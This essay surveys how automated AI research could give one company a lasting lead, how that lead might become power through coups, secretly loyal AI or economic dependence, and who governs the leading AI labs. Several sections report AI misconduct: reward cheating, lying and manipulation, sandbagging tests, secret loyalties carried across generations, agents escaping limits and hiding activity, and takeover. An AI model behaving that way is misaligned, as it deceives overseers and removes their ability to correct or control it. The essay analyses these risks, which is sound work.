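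People may still have to do some research tasks themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much this limits a company with unlimited compute. If people have to do a share *h* of the tasks, research can become at most 1/*h*^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times as productive, where *σ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. At *σ* = 0 it can't at all, so if people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, they could spend all their time on that tenth and research would go at most ten times as fast. At *σ* = 0.5 the limit would be a hundredfold, but only fourfold if people still had to do half the tasks. The larger research ideas still come mostly from people, and even if that were their only remaining task, the time they took over it could greatly affect how fast research went.

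The last limit is the time each improvement takes. In the example with an *r* of 1.5, the tenth doubling takes two weeks, whereas a frontier training run can take three months. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and if this continued, infinitely many would fit into less than 20 months. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this cannot happen unless the time for one trip round the loop, which he calls the *generation time*, shrinks towards zero. He thinks such shrinkage is very unlikely, since every kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time.

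A minimum generation time doesn't prevent very fast progress, because each generation could bring a bigger improvement than the last. The minimum may also be shorter than three months. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get shorter. Companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained instead of starting again. Ord finds it plausible that AI will shorten the loop as far as it can, and that progress will then continue at a much faster but steady rate before levelling off near some upper limit.

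### From speed to a lead

If one company is four months ahead of another and has progressed at ten times the 2026 pace for at least those four months, its lead equals 40 months of progress at the 2026 pace. At that 2026 pace, the rival would need more than three years to reach the leader's current abilities.

Whether such a gap grows depends on *r*. Suppose two companies have equal compute, but one starts fully automating its research four months before the other. If each company's efficiency first doubles after four months, the leader is already twice as efficient when the rival starts. If *r* is 1.5, the rival will have only just completed its fifth doubling when the leader completes its tenth, so the leader will be nearly thirty times as efficient. At the same point, the leader will still be twice as efficient if *r* is 1, but only about 15 per cent more efficient if *r* is 0.8.

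In all three cases, though, the rival is still exactly four months behind, so in four months it will have everything the leader has now. The lead is larger but doesn't last any longer. To make its advantage last, the leader has to use those four months to do something the rival can't later undo. The lead does last if the rival never automates its research and continues at today's pace. A leader ten times as fast then adds nine months of today's progress to the gap every month.

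The gap would also close if the leader neared the limit of what its hardware allows, because it would slow down while its rivals were still catching up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. Ten doublings of efficiency would be only about a thousandfold gain. If the assumption is roughly right, the leader would have time to get far ahead before it slowed down, but the range is wide because nobody knows where the limits are.

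One danger of self-improvement, according to Ord, is that it could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also think that even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

### How rivals catch up

Once a company has shown that something can be done, rivals know where to look and don't have to make every discovery themselves. Within months, and with less training compute, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions this among the puzzles whose answers depend on how fast software improves.

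Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also follow closely. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI by Edwards and Emberson, which put open models four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader went ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, that gap too would grow to 40 months of today's progress. To stay as close as they are now, the developers of open models would have to cut their delay to about 12 days. Their own agents might help them do some of this, since agents do best at well-defined work such as reproducing a known result. But the developers would still have to wait for training runs, and they would need a result to copy.

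A leader can make copying harder by not releasing its best models. One way to copy a model is *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers, and this requires access to the model. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep them was that a release would help competitors. Many also thought a company would gain more from using its compute for its own research than for serving customers.

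The interviewees also saw pressure to release models. Companies have to show investors that their revenue is growing, and one startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy because holding a model back is expensive. A company could also keep its best model private and sell a weaker one distilled from it. Outsiders would then compare open models with the version on sale, so if they measured a delay of four months, the delay behind the company's best model could be much longer. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their predictions are also more than a year old.

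Staff also carry knowledge between companies. An engineer who changes jobs can't take the code with her, but she knows which ideas worked and which failed. Job moves may spread less knowledge as agents do more of the research, because fewer people will understand in detail how the newest systems were developed. Suppliers spread progress too. As Whitfill and Wu note, Nvidia has a huge share of the market for AI chips, so a better chip usually becomes available to several competitors, provided they can afford it and governments let them buy it.

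Stealing the leader's model weights would be the fastest way to close the gap. The thief would get the leader's automated researchers and need only the compute to run them. But the copy would soon be out of date unless the thief had enough compute to keep improving it. If the leader was moving at ten times today's pace, a month without improvements would leave the copy as far behind as ten months would today.

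A rival with more compute could even overtake the leader. If research speeds up in proportion to compute, a company with twice as much will make the same improvements in half the time. If it started four months late, it would catch up four months after starting and then pull ahead. It is therefore hard to judge a lead measured in months without knowing how much hardware each side has.

The leader may be able to buy more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which a better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more compute and data, which make the next model better. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual companies. This loop could make a lead last even if the software loop turned out to be weak, but it is slower because building data centres takes time. Money doesn't guarantee that they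 get built, either. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it could keep speeding up without more staff, compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion driven by software would need this. Their rough answer is that self-sustaining acceleration has not started.

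They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes roughly a 15 per cent improvement in software efficiency. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point gives the company at least 15 per cent more research effort.

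The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rise with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, staff would have needed a gain of around tenfold, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

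The comparison is reassuring, but the threshold could easily be wrong. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study that covered only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate, covering all stages, of a tenfold improvement each year. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

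Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the gain per point appears to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues cite the same work and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They may be right, but their conclusion relies on a trend in a quantity nobody has measured directly.

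Crossing the threshold would not settle the matter either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because it also depends on how returns change later. Agents might do very well until they had used up the easy improvements, or do poorly until they became able to take over the last few tasks that people were holding up. He still counts high returns as evidence for an explosion and low returns as evidence against one, but would also track how the returns are changing and how far companies can shorten the generation time. (Ord's equations use the letter *r* for a different quantity, so his values are not comparable with those of Ho and Whitfill.)

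Experts are similarly divided. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2029 effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 8 per cent. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers had seen more of the technology, but their employers' plans also depended on it.

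A lead can grow without an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. The effect today seems to be much smaller. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, a four-month lead at those tasks equals about eight months of progress at the earlier pace. To tell whether progress is about to speed up further, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and agents, and how long each round of training takes. Companies currently publish very little of this information.

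## How could a lead in AI become power over other people?

A company with much better AI than its rivals could win more customers, but people could still refuse to work for it, and a court could still order it to stop. Its lead would become power over other people once it could ignore such refusals and orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make this possible by doing the work for which rulers have always needed other people. The paper considers systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. These abilities are far beyond what AI had when the paper was published in April 2025.

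### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to arrest a thousand opponents needs police officers and soldiers to do it, officials to keep the records, and taxpayers to fund them all. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay written for a new OpenAI blog but giving only his own views, Dean Ball says political power has always rested on this sort of cooperation. AI might end rulers' need for it and leave the public with little to bargain with. Autonomous weapons could supply the force, software could run the offices, and revenue from data centres could replace taxes on wages.

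Many people obey a ruler they dislike because they need the pay or fear punishment. But they can also refuse, and Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers often refuse orders to help with a coup. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused a national scandal, and Nixon left office the following year.

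A plot that needs many people is also harder to hide. Suppose each person who must know about it has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 people, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90 per cent. Real plotters choose whom to tell, so their odds are better than this, but they still gain a great deal from needing fewer people.

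AI would have to do nearly all the essential work before a ruler could stop worrying about people refusing to cooperate. Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, points out that if a few thousand airport security officers stay at home, air travel in the United States is severely disrupted. As long as a state needs people for some vital jobs, those people can bring it to a halt. But as AI took over more of these jobs, fewer people would have that power, and a ruler could more easily treat a few thousand people well than a few million.

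### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems *singularly loyal* if they serve one person or a small group. "Loyal" here refers only to how the systems behave. Such systems could threaten a democracy only if they fill posts in which a person might have refused an order, and if they put the leader's orders above the law.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to use systems that follow the law. But it could easily happen through a gap in the rules. During a crisis, an army might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone having decided which comes first. The question wouldn't need an answer until the head of state gave an illegal order. A company could make a similar mistake by replacing its senior engineers with an AI system that follows every legal instruction,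 including unethical ones.

Heads of government, military commanders and company executives are best placed to obtain such a workforce. They already have the right to give orders, so a request for obedient systems looks normal. Telling the systems to refuse unlawful orders is a sensible precaution, but in a constitutional crisis two authorities may disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also know less than a human officer about outside events, and a leader could give it false news to make an illegal order seem legal.

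Governments can make this kind of coup harder by buying military AI from several suppliers and by never letting one person direct enough of it to seize power. Armies also probably won't train their robots on coup attempts, so a would-be ruler, like plotters before him, couldn't be sure his forces would obey him, and he could go to prison if he guessed wrong. But if he had private access to better AI, he might be able to use it to predict how the robots would behave.

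### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution or the public while it advances someone else's interests, as a human spy does. People can object to a system that openly serves one leader, but they may not notice a secret loyalty. A backdoor makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, whereas a secretly loyal system would pursue that person's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen.

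A coup by this means would require someone to create the loyalty without colleagues noticing. The loyalty would also have to survive testing and further training, and an army or government would have to adopt the system or one of its descendants. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to hide even the first step from staff at a prominent company, because it would take a lot of technical work. Automating AI research would make this easier, since AI could do the work and fewer people would see it. They consider executives at a leading AI company the most likely culprits, but senior employees, government officials and foreign agents might also try.

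A secretly loyal generation of AI systems can help make the next one loyal too. Versions of Hyperagents passed down an insecure habit, which shows that unwanted traits can be inherited, though that habit was far simpler than a loyalty. More generations also give investigators more chances to find the loyalty. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each generation, they would miss it through five generations 59 per cent of the time, but through twenty only 12 per cent of the time. This assumes that each check is independent and equally good. If secretly loyal systems do the checking, the later checks may find almost nothing.

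The main safeguards are therefore people who still understand what the company is training, and outside auditors who can examine it. Davidson and colleagues think auditors may still be able to detect a secret loyalty, because creating one might require unusual training that they could spot in the training data. But auditors could fail if the company refused to hand over the data on security grounds, or if its AI was much better than theirs. A secretly loyal system could also do damage long before anyone put it in a weapon, by giving bad advice to its owner's opponents.

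### Exclusive access to the best systems

Someone who controlled much better AI than everyone else could gain power even if no army or government used it. The AI could look for gaps in a constitution, plan a propaganda campaign, break into computers or design weapons. Others with equally good systems could use them to respond, so the danger depends on how unequal access is.

Access to AI could become more unequal if fewer companies can keep up. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues reported that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold a year. Davidson also estimated a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years of progress in the first four months after AI took over AI R&D. Governments might also merge the remaining projects for security. But the compute needed to reach any given level of ability was falling threefold a year, which helps latecomers.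 More than twenty groups had trained the most expensive models since 2020, up from four between 2000 and 2020.

Access could narrow inside a company too. Researchers currently need powerful models to do their jobs. If AI does the research instead, the company can withdraw their access on security grounds, and a chief executive might exempt himself from the restrictions and from monitoring. A head of government could demand the same exemption, citing national security. Each restriction might be reasonable, since a model that can break into computers is dangerous if misused, but together they could leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has.

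The obvious remedy is to give more people access to the best AI systems. Rose Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she would like several branches of government to have them. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) suggests the more drastic step of requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would make it much harder to keep a secret lead, but it would also put the most dangerous models on the market. Giving the models only to courts, legislatures and independent agencies would avoid that, but those bodies would need the compute and staff to use them.

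### Four routes to control

Cotra describes how a company leader might take power. A company is a few months ahead when AI research speeds up, and its AI soon becomes so much better that no other system can defend against it. Police forces and the army then have to rely on that company's AI for protection, even against that same AI. If the company has trained it to obey the chief executive, he controls the state's defences. He might also keep the best systems to himself and use them to develop weapons. Davidson and colleagues add that he could hack robots the army already owns. He might not need many, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

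A head of government already commands the army, appoints officials and can demand access to a company's systems. She only needs better AI than her opponents at home, not the best in the world. She could replace officials with AI systems that obey her and use them for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Every step might look legal, and there might never be a military coup. An autocrat has already removed most of the checks on his power at home, so a lead in AI would matter to him mainly abroad. With a large enough lead, he might prevent other countries from developing powerful AI or build weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did.

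If a company and a government worked together, the company could supply the AI and the government could supply the police, the army and the legal authority that would otherwise stand in the company's way. One partner could also turn on the other. Davidson and colleagues imagine a US government that merges all frontier AI development into a single project in 2030 and puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them make every later generation secretly loyal to him. The army buys the resulting systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. This fictional scenario shows how a president who centralised AI development to gain power might hand that power to whoever ran the project.

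Economic dependence could concentrate power even if nobody plotted to seize it. Most people live mainly on income from their work, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that capital is distributed far more unequally than the ability to work. If AI did most jobs, more income would go to the owners of AI companies, data centres and land. This would be a large change from today, when no company earns even 1 per cent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

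A successful company might eventually outgrow the state. If the company produced 1 per cent of a country's output and doubled in size every year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would account for half of all output in about seven years. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, this would take about twenty years. Davidson and colleagues mention this route without judging how plausible it is, and point out that the company might never have to break a law, because it could buy what it wanted. A government could tax the company or break it up long before then, but would have to act while it was still stronger than the company.

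Voters might not object. In her interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar imagines elections won by whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads. The voters may be better off than anyone alive today. But if they later wanted something that the oligarchs didn't, they could not threaten to strike and might have no independent source of news.

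Woodhouse compares this future to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose government makes money by leasing mines to foreign companies and so has little incentive to pay for education or decent housing. He concludes from such examples that democracy is impossible where labour is worth little. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so institutions that citizens control before the oil money arrives may survive it. Norwegians still run their own ministries, hospitals and oil rigs, though, and no oil-rich country has shown what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

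### How likely are these routes?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the *alignment problem*, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

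Heads of government account for most of that 23 per cent. In the two likeliest scenarios, either an autocracy gains a lead in AI over the democracies, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could anticipate the threat and has the means to stop it.

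These figures are largely one person's judgments. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. Such a model can make the judgments consistent but not more accurate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise estimates of catastrophic risk in general, and calls for examining the pathways and the assumptions behind the mathematics. By that standard, the ranking of the routes is more useful than the 23 per cent, because anyone can examine the reason for it, which is that governments have armies, police forces and legal powers that companies lack.

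The number is also easy to misread because it applies only if both assumptions come true. Someone who gave that an even chance would cut it to between 11 and 12 per cent, and would still have to estimate the risk if the assumptions fail. A world run by 500 oligarchs wouldn't count, although most people in it would have no more say than under a dictator. The estimate may therefore leave out much of the danger from slow economic dependence.

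### When AI systems hold the power

Davidson and colleagues point out that if developers don't solve alignment, a coup leader could seize power with AI systems that only appeared loyal, then lose it to them. AI systems might also take power without any human plotter. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself.

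Christiano is concerned that training rewards high scores and that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. For a much more capable system, the surest way to get a high score might be to prevent anyone from interfering, which it could do through hacking, persuasion, robots or new weapons.

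Christiano says that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and didn't have the ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, so although the incident shows that many agents can coordinate, escape their limits and hide what they are doing, it gives much less evidence about whether they would try to rule anyone. The Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. But a system that blindly pursued a badly chosen goal could do the same harm without volition in any deep sense.

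Christiano also thinks the danger may be close. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the host describes him as giving a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. That is a forecast of what AI could do, not of whether an attempt will happen. It can't be added to the 23 per cent, which concerns a different question and assumes that alignment is solved.

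People could also lose power to AI systems much more slowly, without any attempt at a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so other companies follow. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, which gives it less reason to please workers. Voters might still try to protect jobs by law, but the companies can spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and every success makes them richer. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

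This differs from rule by a few rich owners because even the owners may lose control. An investor could overrule the AI that manages her money, but if its decisions are usually better than hers, she will fall behind investors who let their AIs decide. She keeps formal authority while the AI makes the decisions in practice, and this can happen without anyone being deceived or threatened.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that institutions look after people only because they need them. Many countries pay pensions to citizens who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and they have children who work and pay taxes, so it is hard to say how generous a state would be if nobody's work mattered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating all delegation as disempowerment. By their definition, people are permanently disempowered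 only when they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights can still replace the software. To show that gradual disempowerment would be permanent, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that people would lose the ability to replace such systems almost everywhere at once. Their account of how pressures spread from the economy to politics and culture gives reason to fear this but does not prove it.

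Some people might hand over power to AI on purpose. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that top AI executives are pushing back against the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The report relies on unnamed sources. Mowshowitz says most AI companies and their leaders know the idea is deeply unwanted, but he thinks they have no better plan. If he is right, they could end up handing over power without ever having chosen to.

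### What could stop it

A company that wanted to overpower its government would start out subject to that government's laws. Its data centres need electricity and land, and the police can arrest its executives. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, replied that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, at least partly, than to be overpowered by them. The executive branch might then control what the most advanced AI is trained to value and who may use it. Nationalisation would protect the state from the company, but it would also give a head of government most of what she needed to seize power herself.

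A government also has to notice the threat. Davidson and colleagues warn that a company's leaders could hide how good their internal systems are, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests. A government that notices the threat might still choose not to act. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. But Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, so a president allied with an AI company could protect it from rules that most voters want.

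Physical force takes time to build, however good the plans are. A drone factory needs machines, parts and power, and suppliers may question unusually large orders for motors. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. This makes it hard to believe that a company could secretly build an army in a few months.

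Someone trying to seize power with AI might not need to build a robot army if the state had already automated its own. If they gained control of the army's robots by hacking or through secret loyalties, they would have a force ready to use. Governments could prevent this by keeping enough human soldiers, but they may not want to. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between states to push armies towards automation. They also cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 once the robots are mass-produced. The pace at which armies replace people may therefore matter as much as the pace of AI progress.

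If one country nears a decisive lead, its rivals will respond, perhaps by sabotaging its data centres, stealing its models or threatening war. Chan and colleagues worry about this because a state that fears permanent inferiority has a reason to strike first. Rivals could prevent one country from dominating the others, but do terrible harm in the process. They would also do little to protect people whose ruler used AI only against his own citizens.

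Access to AI may spread before anyone can exploit a lead. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that competition between companies makes a monopoly less likely, and that open models reduce the risk further. Widely available AI would help people defend their computers, and different companies' systems could check one another. Theft also spreads access. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access to the best models than the US government has.

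Cotra agrees that several equally capable companies would limit the power of any one of them, but she notes that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. She also worries that developers train their systems in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems running the US and Chinese armies both had goals their makers didn't intend, they might cooperate against both governments. Having many suppliers would then protect people from an ambitious executive but not from the AI. Naam says he would reconsider his preference if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

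The most general reply is that these objections all rely on institutions that have never faced an opponent with far better AI. Chan and colleagues argue that such institutions can restrain an actor only if it isn't hugely better at planning and acting. A regulator with 50 investigators can supervise a company with a few thousand employees because the company also needs weeks to prepare its documents and its lawyers make mistakes. If the company had millions of expert AI agents, it could answer every question with a thousand pages, find every gap in the rules and move on to something new before the investigators had finished reading. Rivals would restore the balance only if their AI stayed close enough to the company's in ability.

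Chan and colleagues don't say how big the gap would have to be, and the answer surely depends on the check on power in question. Audits, lawsuits and negotiations depend heavily on which side understands more, so a lead in AI could weaken them early. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI may surpass people at hacking and mathematics long before it does so at everything else, which would leave time to strengthen other checks. They add that better AI could make the world more stable in fields where defence has the advantage. A government that controls the electricity supply can switch off a data centre however clever the AI inside it is. But officials would first have to recognise the danger, and Chan and colleagues warn that someone with privileged access to such AI could use it to persuade those officials.

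## Who decides how these systems are built, used and stopped?

At the leading AI companies, a chief executive and a few senior colleagues decide which models to train, release or hold back. Most other people with a say can act only indirectly, by replacing those executives, writing rules for them or withholding money. A company with many overseers can therefore still release a dangerous model before any of them can act.

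### From a shareholder's vote to a released model

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive to run the company and can dismiss him. A shareholder who thinks a new model is too dangerous can't stop its release herself. She has to persuade enough other shareholders to replace the directors, and the new directors then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could take months, and by then millions of people might be using the model.

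OpenAI has a shorter route to stopping a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a Safety and Security Committee outside the company's management can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the committee can overrule Altman about one model without having to remove him.

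It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. The October 2024 version of its safety policy left the final judgement on safeguards to the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The board now also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's share prospectus that explicitly sends decisions about dangerous models to the board.

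### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company but controls it because it can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confirmed both powers in an agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025.

The agreement is stronger than a promise because OpenAI can't simply drop it, but it may not last in its present form. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

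Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they may have to check decisions they helped make. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who has warned of an AI takeover, joined that board in September 2026. He attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer but can't vote.

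On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors put great pressure on the board, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, whose refusal to cooperate protected him. If AI agents did most of the staff's work, a revolt would matter less. That would make it easier for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive, but also for a chief executive to ignore his staff.

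### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 after the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To sell shares to the public, Anthropic first had to file an S-1, a document that describes its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out two special kinds of share that carry no right to profits but give control to a trust and to the company's founders.

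Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the company's seven directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, but one seat was empty when Anthropic first filed publicly in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could surely recognise a dishonest executive, but they might need outside help to tell whether a model is dangerous.

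Even if the trustees did recognise one, they could not order Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, by themselves. They would have to work through the directors they elect, and replace any who disagreed.

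The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split evenly between the two groups, even though the trust was entitled to a majority. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

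The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds no founders' share in the first. The share now belongs to a company owned by seven founders, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can decide how to vote it. If they can't form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears only once the number of these founders in that company has been below three for 90 days.

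According to the share listing in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or around a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. They would then gain less from Anthropic's profits but keep every vote that the special share carries. Having less to gain could make them less tempted to take risks for money, but shareholders who disliked their decisions could not outvote them, however little of the company the founders still owned.

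The founders can't remove the trust's directors in an ordinary vote. But *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, describes a large majority of shareholders as a check on the trustees and says the majority required would grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. If he is right, the trust is a strong check on a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but a much weaker one on a chief executive who still has it, as Altman did in 2023.

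### Google, Meta and xAI

The founders' power is simpler to describe at the other three companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google, because some of their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes in the same way. If Meta's directors tried to dismiss him, he could replace them. The Legal 500 reports that a lawsuit in Delaware is challenging a change to Meta's shares meant to preserve his control. xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs and controls. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026.

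None of these companies has a body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust above its board. This doesn't prove that they make worse decisions, and Google's AI division answers to the executives of a much larger company. But if Zuckerberg or Musk wanted to release a model against everyone's advice, the people most able to stop him would be in governments and courts.

### Investors, suppliers and governments

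Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they generally can't affect a shareholder vote or an election of directors "regardless of how they vote". They still have some influence because they can sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Investors are more likely to use this influence to demand growth than caution, although a serious accident could frighten them.

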